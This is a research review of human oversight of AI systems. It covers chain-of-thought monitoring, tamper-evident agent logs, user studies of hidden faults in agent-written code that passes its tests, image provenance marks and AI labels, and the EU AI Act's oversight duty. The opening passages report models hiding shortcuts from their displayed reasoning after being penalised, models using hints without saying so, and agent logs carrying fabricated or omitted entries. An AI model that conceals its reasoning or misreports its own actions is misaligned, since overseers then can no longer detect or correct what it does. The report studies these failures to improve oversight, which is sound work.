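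Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with that ability could more easily leave something out.

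Displayed reasoning may be more reliable for hard steps than for easy ones. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models on questions that came with hints. The models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required computation. This is probably because a model has to write out a long calculation to complete it, but can use a simple hint without writing anything. If the same holds for web tasks, the reasoning would be least reliable for small decisions such as guessing a ticket price.

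*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, actions, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and build interfaces for users to inspect these records. It also asks the organisations that deploy agents to make any later change to the records detectable.

A common way to detect altered entries is a hash chain. Software computes a short code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. That person could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so an independent party needs to hold a copy of a recent code for comparison. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this purpose.

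A hash chain protects log entries from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that they are true or complete. If an agent logs three items when the cart holds two, the chain preserves the false entry, and it can't reveal an action that the agent never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

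The paper also points out that proving an agent broke a rule is easier than proving it kept to one. A single authentic entry can show that an agent made a payment without permission. Showing that it made no such payments requires an independent record that would have captured all of them. The bank's statement could serve as that record for a particular account, but the agent's own log could not, because it isn't independent.

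## Passing tests as evidence that agent-written code is right

People can check an agent's code by running it and looking at the results, rather than relying on the agent's account of its work. A test automates this by running part of the program on a chosen input and comparing the output with the answer somebody expected. If the two match, the interface usually shows a green tick.

Developers who let agents write code rely heavily on the ticks that mark passing tests. A tick takes a second to read, while the code might take an hour. The tick means only that the program gave the expected answer on the inputs somebody thought to try, but people can easily take it to mean that the code is correct.

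### A billing program that ignores refunds

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers notice when agent-written code passes its tests but is wrong. In one task, a coding agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's function ignored refunds too, but it passed all the checks supplied with the task.

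Some invented amounts show how that can happen:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 charge approved | $40 | $40 | Pass |
| $40 charge approved, $15 charge cancelled | $40 | $40 | Pass |
| $40 charge approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 | Fail |

Repeating the first two tests with a thousand different amounts would not expose the mistake. The second test is sensible because it covers a special case from the requirements, but the agent got a different special case wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund makes the mistake obvious, because the total should be zero. A programmer could also find it by reading the code.

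Tests that the agent writes itself can also repeat the mistakes in its code. For example, an agent that has misunderstood refunds may write a test that wrongly expects $40 in the third row, and its program will pass because it contains the same mistake.

### The experiment with 36 programmers

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden fault, but the checks passed.

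Participants could reopen the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of checks before they could hand in their work, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were usable results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks:

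| Task | Hidden fault | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
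| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |

The billing fault was the easiest to find, perhaps because most people know what a refund should do. The fault in the last row came from a single extra character, "<=" where the program needed "<". Because results varied so much between faults, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

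### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks. In 40, they examined a risk related to the requirements, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could reveal the fault. Participants recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults without a targeted test.

The 43 misses divide up as follows:

| What happened | Missed faults |
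|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

General checking included rerunning the example from the task or asking the agent to "check" its code. Rerunning an example that contains no refund can't expose a fault in how the program handles refunds. One participant ran the tests and the supplied checks: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested that and found the fault.

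Most people who missed a fault had therefore made some effort. They lacked a good idea of what might be wrong more often than they lacked effort, and it is harder to give people that idea than to remind them to be careful.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the checking an observer can see) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). Participants did extra checking in 92% of cases, but more often than not they failed to find and fix the fault.

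Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the back-to-back classes, where only one person in 12 fixed the fault, was 4.08.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than people who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use these ratings to compare reviewers.

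Time was a better sign of whether participants had fixed the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

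Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who had used agents more did no better, so delegating work apparently hadn't taught them to check it.

After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the next three, up from 28%. They did extra checking about as often as before but recognised more of the faults, and their confidence barely changed. Because everyone got the feedback, practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect that "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work seldom get such prompt and complete feedback on the code they approved.

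A recent visible failure may also make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. The researchers treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

The drop to 9% is another reason to doubt that alertness fades this quickly. Participants fixed about 39% of the hidden faults that came before a visible failure, so if the failure made them alert and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%. Chance variation in a group of six seems at least as likely an explanation.

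### How developers check agents at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described setting limits for the agent beforehand, planning the work with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it, and they talked most about reviewing the result.

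Several people treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. One found it easier to look at test results than to read the code, and had the agent keep working until the tests passed. Another would stop reading the code if the tests were good enough, but said that "humans need to review and be 100% responsible for test cases". This is a reasonable position, but people then have to verify that the tests are right.

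The developers also took other shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, or treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed 10 practitioners for *Waypoint* (2026) and found almost the reverse habit. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo the changes. On a team, both the plan and the code go unchecked if one person skips checking the plan because they expect a later code review, and another skips that review because the plan was approved.

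In other ways, developers adjusted their checking sensibly. One read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let agents run freely on demo prototypes. Their habit of trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is harder to defend. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

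Developers also complained that they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Tests are very useful here because rerunning a hundred old ones takes little effort and can show that a correction has broken something that used to work. But they can't show that the agent has handled a new requirement correctly until somebody writes a test for it.

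These interviews show what developers do but not how many faults they miss. The laboratory study counts the misses, but its conditions differ from ordinary work in several ways:

- The stakes were low. One participant said they would have checked more on a high-stakes task.
- Hidden faults were very common. About half of the agent's programs that passed the supplied checks at first were wrong.
- The researchers planted the faults, and today's best agents may make different ones.
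- Nobody else reviewed the code, and no customer used it.
- Each task involved one short function with its requirements written down.

Participants probably missed more than a professional team would, because the stakes were low and there was no second reviewer. But the short functions and written requirements made checking easier. People can't test requirements they don't know about, and practitioners told Felder and colleagues about one constraint buried in another team's wiki and others that existed only "in someone's head".

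The cost-of-checking rule also implies that careful checking is worth less when faults are rarer. If 1 program in 100 that passes its tests has a hidden fault, and five extra minutes of checking per program finds half of these faults, each fault found takes nearly 17 hours of checking. That time is worth spending on software that bills a million customers, but not on a prototype that will be thrown away next week.

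### Checking the tests instead of the code

Some researchers propose that people review a short statement of what a program should do and have a computer check the code against it. One kind of statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. For the billing program, an assertion might require the total to equal approved charges minus refunds.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can reliably review assertions written by AI. They showed short functions with such assertions to 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Participants had to assume that the function was right and judge whether the assertion described it correctly.

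Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both, at roughly 4 out of 5. One function checked whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given distance. The incorrect assertion for this function left out pairs of equal numbers, so it would raise an error if the program correctly reported that 5 and 5 are close. Only 18% of participants who saw this assertion judged it incorrect.

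These reviewers approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so their approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 90% of an AI's assertions were correct, about 93% of the approved ones would be. A team that spent two minutes reviewing each assertion would gain very little and would throw away about a quarter of the correct ones.

Explanations in ordinary language didn't improve people's judgements overall. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion required led to lower accuracy than exact ones, but raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. Explanations affect chatbot users in much the same way, but these readers knew how to program and had the code in front of them.

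Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they relied partly on a feeling that an assertion looked right or wrong, they misjudged it in 7 of 12 cases. They looked for counterexamples, inputs on which the assertion would fail, mostly after they had begun to suspect a mistake. A reviewer would do better to look for one before deciding, although finding a good counterexample takes the same imagination as writing a good test.

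The assertions came from older models, but this matters less than in a study of AI ability because the experiment measured how well people judge assertions. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that people will find the remaining ones easier to spot. Programming experience had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about the apparent benefit of skill in the smaller study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

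### The effort of checking

Checking AI-written code is tiring even when the AI helps. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks. They compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions inside the code, a chat window and structured prompting. AI reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness.

But it also created a different kind of work, which Fan and colleagues call verification load. They estimate it from failures, the time before the code first compiles, how much code people rewrite, and how often people pause or switch what they are doing. This load partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next. The study took place mostly in single sessions, so it can't show the effects of reviewing agents' code all day for a year.

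This measure of load needs careful interpretation, because a pause can be a sign of good checking. In the hidden-fault experiment, people spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded. A company that redesigned its interface to eliminate pauses might reduce the measured load by getting people to think less.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased workload for people trying to understand code, at every code size and level of experience, because they had to follow the code and also compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. This result may be less favourable than Fan and colleagues' because the task was different. AI saves people typing when they have to write code, which offsets the work of checking, but it saves them less work when they only have to understand the code.

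The effort may also explain why engineers studied in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) consistently felt more productive with AI assistants while their experience of the work got worse. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code changes came to approve more and comment less. Fatigue could explain this trend, as could growing trust in good code.

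### Showing what nobody has tested

A single green tick combines everything the tests covered and gives no sign of what they left out. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces make clear what passing checks establish, highlight untested requirements and help people construct relevant tests. For the billing program, such a display might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
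| Add approved charges | 3 tests passed |
| Leave out cancelled charges | 1 test passed |
| Subtract refunds | No test |

The last row would point the reviewer to the fault, so they wouldn't have to guess where it is. The results would have to come from software that ran the tests, because ticks based on an agent's own report may only make people more confident in its mistakes.

Matching tests to requirements is harder. A common measure, code coverage, records which lines of a program ran during the tests. If the faulty program handles refunds and cancellations on the same line, testing a cancelled charge marks that line as covered, so the measure doesn't show that refunds are untested.

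Mutation testing is more informative. Software introduces small, deliberate errors into the program and reruns the tests to see whether they catch them. If it changes the program to add refunds to the total and every test still passes, none of the tests depends on how the program treats refunds. Kaufman and colleagues used a score of this kind to measure how completely each correct assertion described its function. Participants' ratings of completeness correlated only weakly with the score (0.18), so the automatic measure could help with something people judge poorly.

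An interface could also run an untested case and show the outcome in plain words: "A member was charged $40 and refunded $40. The program gives a total of $40." Even someone who can't program could see that this total is wrong. Participants in the experiment recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence of it. They had usually chosen the test themselves and knew what they were looking for, so people might do less well with examples that software chose. If the agent chose the examples, it could leave out refunds for the same reason it got them wrong in the code.

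People can reduce this risk by deciding what counts as success before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, which turns an agent's plan into a structured document where developers can challenge assumptions and add acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work has to meet. In a study of 16 developers, they compared it with the planning modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. Developers also reported more control, but the review took longer.

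Feeling in control doesn't show that people would catch more faults, since most people who missed the hidden faults also felt confident. But someone who knows the business can quickly write a criterion such as "a refund reduces the member's total". If they write it before the agent starts, it can become a test that doesn't depend on how the agent understood the task.

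## Origin marks on images and video

Someone who doubts a program can run it and look at the result, but a person who sees a video of a flooded street on social media usually can't go there and look. They may instead be able to check the video's provenance, the record of where it came from and how people have changed it. Some platforms and programs show provenance with a mark on the picture, such as an icon that opens its history or a label that reads "AI-generated".

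Origin marks describe how somebody made an image or video. Viewers mostly want to know whether the event it shows, such as a street flooding, really happened, and they can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### How Content Credentials work

The best-known system is Content Credentials, which follows a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, started the work in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Sony, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok have since joined the coalition.

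Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of the flood with a camera that supports the standard. The record might grow and then disappear as follows:

1. The camera notes facts about the picture, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and stores it in the image file.
4. A picture editor crops the photograph and brightens it. On export, the editing program creates a second record, which lists these changes, includes a hash of the new version and refers back to the camera's record. The program signs this one.
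5. A reader opens the picture on the newspaper's website. Software checks the signatures, the signers' certificates and the hash, then shows a mark. Clicking the mark opens the history.
6. The reader uploads the picture to a social network, which compresses it and discards the record. People who see this copy see no mark.

In the last step, the network would have to add a new record of the compression and sign it. Compression changes the image data, so the hash in the old record would no longer match.

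C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls each signed bundle a manifest. C2PA recommends creating a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when someone exports a file from an editing program, because signing takes effort and long histories are harder to check. A file's history therefore summarizes the important steps rather than listing every change.

Users can also lose the record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button in OpenAI's video generator Sora kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Taking a screenshot also removes the credentials.

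### What a valid mark proves

A valid mark shows who signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. An X.509 certificate identifies the signer (C2PA, 2025). Websites use the same type of certificate for secure connections.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the C2PA standard, points out that the standard's check for changes covers only certain parts of a file. It argues that the check should cover everything, including information stored outside the C2PA record. The analysis also notes that C2PA's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity, although some of its advocates have suggested otherwise.

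A valid mark doesn't show that the scene is what it seems. A photographer can stage an event, or photograph a screen that displays a fake. The caption can also be false. People shared a real photograph in which the camera angle makes a meteor appear to be falling into a volcano's crater. They claimed that it had fallen in, but it probably landed about 10 kilometres away. The photograph's provenance record could be complete and correct, and the claim would still be wrong. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) used this picture in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* to test how people respond to provenance.

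The signer may also be mistaken or dishonest about how the file was made. A signature lets people identify who made a statement, but they still need a reason to believe that person or company.

A missing mark proves very little, because many real pictures never had one and anyone can remove one. Content Credentials are therefore more useful for documenting an honest photographer's picture than for exposing a forger.

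### Watermarks and detectors

Other methods try to identify a file after someone has stripped its record:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record (Content Credentials) | A device or program attaches a signed history | Easy to remove |
| Invisible watermark | An AI generator hides a pattern in the pixels or sound | Covers only generators that add it, and editing can damage it |
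| Fingerprint | A service compares the file with compact descriptions of known files | Recognises only files already in its database, and can confuse similar ones |
| AI detector | A model looks for statistical traces of AI generation | Can only estimate, and may fail on new generators or compressed files |

Watermarks seem to survive uploading much better than signed records. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated files to four social networks and downloaded them again where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files from the generators they cover. These tools detect signals in the picture itself, which compression doesn't necessarily destroy. The two methods can also be combined by giving the watermark an identifier that leads to a stored copy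 of the signed record.

Recognising a known watermark is much easier than judging whether a picture looks artificial. When NewsGuard gave Google's Gemini five images from Google's own generator with the visible watermark removed, Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. But ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake Sora videos, according to The Decoder. A chatbot that can't read the relevant watermark has to guess, and people may mistake its guess for the result of a technical check.

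*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), examined signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet*, the report concluded that no single method is reliable and that even combinations have limits. Microsoft helped found the effort behind Content Credentials, so it had no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

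### The padlock and the company name

Web browsers used marks based on certificates long before social networks did, and researchers have studied those marks at a much larger scale.

For years, browsers showed a verified company name beside the web address of some sites, such as banks. To have its name shown, a company had to buy an Extended Validation certificate and go through checks that took days or weeks. Criminals who copied a bank's website weren't supposed to be able to get a certificate in the bank's name, so an alert customer could notice that the name was missing.

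In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested whether customers would notice. For two weeks, they hid the company name from a random 1% of users of the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Each group included millions of installations.

| Behaviour on sites with a verified name | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
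| Page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Security panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

People submitted forms and used their card details about equally often whether or not the site's verified name was visible. They opened the security panel far more often when the name was visible, but rarely did anything in it. Some may have been curious, and others may have clicked on the large indicator by accident. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, one of the 20 most popular sites with verified names had significantly fewer visits when its name wasn't shown.

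This is strong evidence that people don't notice a missing name when everything else looks right, as it would on a perfect copy of a bank's website. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the name is useless to someone who is already suspicious because of a strange web address.

In a follow-up survey, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw a verified name with the wrong country code, such as Mexico's or Russia's. At most 8% of any group mentioned anything odd about the code, and the wrong codes didn't make people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

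Chrome moved the company name into the security panel in 2019. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves the display couldn't work, but argues that the research as a whole justified the change. Firefox made the same move, and Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, cited doubts about whether users notice when a positive indicator is absent. Callan (2019), in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, called the move a mistake and wanted browsers to show the information better. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells certificates, but the argument has some merit, since one design's failure doesn't prove that every design would fail.

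The padlock's problem was that many people misunderstood it. It meant that the connection to a website was secure, so outsiders couldn't read or alter the data on the way, but not that the site's owner was honest. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users what the padlock meant, and only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else. About half thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

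The participants also looked at an unfamiliar online shop. When the padlock was shown, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when it was missing. This is consistent with the field test, in which everyone could still see the padlock. The survey also asked people to assess the shop's security, which would have made them look more carefully than they normally do.

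By 2023, the browser padlock barely distinguished one site from another. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* reports that more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used secure connections, and quotes Chrome's security team as saying that nearly all phishing sites did too. In version 117, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon.

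Few people used the information in the company name, though it was useful, and many people noticed the padlock but read too much into it. People could also fail to use the information in marks on pictures, or read too much into the marks.

### How people interpret provenance

Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it, on five-point scales. Then they rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a C2PA history.

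In some feeds, a few of the histories were marked "incomplete", which can happen when somebody edits a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard. Others were marked "invalid", which indicates tampering with the record.

| Post | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive composite, lifestyle topic | −0.75 | −0.92 |
| Deceptive composite, national topic | −0.65 | −0.82 |
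| Accurate claim, normal history | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Accurate claim, incomplete history | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Accurate claim, invalid history | −1.14 | −1.24 |

(The last three rows are from feeds that contained all three kinds of history.)

The histories were useful against composites, which are pictures made by combining several others. Participants could see the original pictures in the history, which gave them direct evidence of the deception. They could check the picture for themselves, much as a reader can check a chatbot's claim against a quotation beside it.

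But a faulty record made people doubt accurate posts, and an invalid one reduced their agreement with a true claim by more than a full point. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the picture. A photographer who uses an old editing program could therefore look like a forger. The estimate for accurate posts with incomplete records comes from a single news article, so its exact size means little.

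Changing the icon's design or wording made no detectable difference. The study can't show whether people would notice the icon in ordinary use, because participants saw an overview of it beforehand and then had to judge each post. No participants rated the posts twice without histories, so some of the change may come from seeing the posts a second time. Three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, which helped create the standard, but if anything this makes the unfavourable results more convincing.

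### Labels that people treat as verdicts

An "AI-generated" label is simpler and easier to read than a history. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels help people recognise false claims. In the survey, 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim.

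One group saw no labels. Another saw a correct label on every AI-generated image. For a third group, the researchers put labels on a third of the human-made images and removed them from a third of the AI-generated ones. Compared with having no labels, the two versions with labels had these effects overall:

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Better |
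| AI-generated | True | Worse |
| Human-made | False | Worse |
| Human-made | True | No significant difference |

People apparently took a label to mean that the claim was false, and no label to mean that it was true. The labels therefore helped with the posts they were meant for, but made people more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. This side effect is serious because old photographs with new captions are a common form of misinformation.

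The effects were small, though. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI-generated image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. Their overall ability to separate true claims from false ones was slightly worse with labels, but that difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers themselves wrote the true claims for the AI-generated images because they couldn't find enough real examples. People may become less suspicious of such images as honest uses become more common.

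Research on fact-checking found a similar effect, called the implied truth effect. When only some posts have a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. It may not apply to every kind of AI label, however, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI labels on headlines that did not find it.

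About 76% of the people who saw labels in the survey wanted them on real platforms anyway. But 67% of the group with perfect labelling thought they had noticed an AI-generated image without a label. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but people evidently can't tell from looking at a feed whether its labels are complete.

More detailed labels might reduce the confusion. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a system in which creators can disclose the original image, the instructions they gave to the AI, their purpose and the parts of the picture that the AI generated. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers used this information, but those who thought well of the disclosure didn't always trust what the picture showed. This is arguably the right response. If a creator discloses that they made up a picture of an air strike, viewers have good reason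 to trust that account, but not to treat the picture as evidence of the strike.

Creators also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. One person in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, and worried that a label would make people assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. The more strongly viewers react to a label, the more an honest creator loses by using one.

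### What platforms actually show

In October 2025, the Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The wording was "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI.

That test used only one video, but larger audits also found many gaps. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator reported on a later test in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own audit in September 2026, using 17 files from ten AI tools.

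| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's later test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, especially on Instagram, but the two tests used different files, and each percentage in the last column is based on 17 uploads at most. Platforms still missed files that should have been easy to label. For example, TikTok says it looks for C2PA records but didn't label an Adobe image that had one. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where the research on browsers suggests few people will find them.

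Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI-related terms and for sensitive subjects such as war, floods and elections, then classified a random 500 by hand. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on the sensitive subjects had a label applied by the platform. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The annotators judged by eye and counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

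With coverage this low, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is genuine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 realistic posts are deepfakes, and a platform labels a third of the deepfakes and none of the genuine posts. About 133 of the 933 unlabelled posts would be deepfakes. The missing label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from 20% to 14%, so people who treat unlabelled posts as genuine are making a mistake.

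### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. It also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose visibly that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. That exception could cover a large share of the people who post on social media.

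Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the act shortly beforehand and gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The September audit fell within this grace period, so it can't show how well the duty works. The European Commission has also organised work on a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply.

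Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, a deepfake can show a person or event that isn't real, as long as it could plausibly exist and viewers could take the picture for genuine. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened can count, but a picture of a dragon generally doesn't. Cropping a picture or adjusting its colours doesn't count as manipulation.

The AI Act's marking duty applies when a company's system generates a file, but the audits show that platforms often remove the mark later. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't strictly require them. Guidance under that law recommends that platforms keep labels on election-related content when people reshare it.

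California's AI Transparency Act deals with platforms more directly. The AI providers it covers must embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. Under an October 2025 amendment, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. Large platforms must make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available" from 1 January 2027. (The Post's report implied that this would start in 2026.) Platforms can't display records they have discarded, so the law gives them a reason to keep them. Repeating the Post's test in 2027 would be a simple way to check whether they do.

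## The European Union's duty to make AI systems overseeable

The EU's AI Act also deals with AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Article 14 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Unlike the Act's labelling duties, this one doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed it until at least December 2027.

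An experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals gives good reason to doubt the article's premise that people who understand an AI system and can overrule it will correct its mistakes.

### Which systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. There are two main groups:

- Systems for sensitive uses, which the Act lists in its Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
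- AI safety components in products that need a third-party assessment under other EU laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

A system for one of the listed uses can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider has to document why. Most chatbots and coding agents aren't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't govern Claude Code's approval prompts when a programmer uses it to build a website. Article 14 would normally apply to an agent that ranked job applicants.

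### What people must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency towards automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
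- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article mentions "human-machine interface tools" but leaves their design to the provider.

Overriding an AI system's output can be much easier than reversing it. A recruiter can click once to override a recommended rejection. If the software has already sent 400 rejection emails, the recruiter has to find the applicants and reopen their files, and some may have taken other jobs. A hiring system that sends its own emails would therefore need either a pause before sending or a way to restore applications afterwards.

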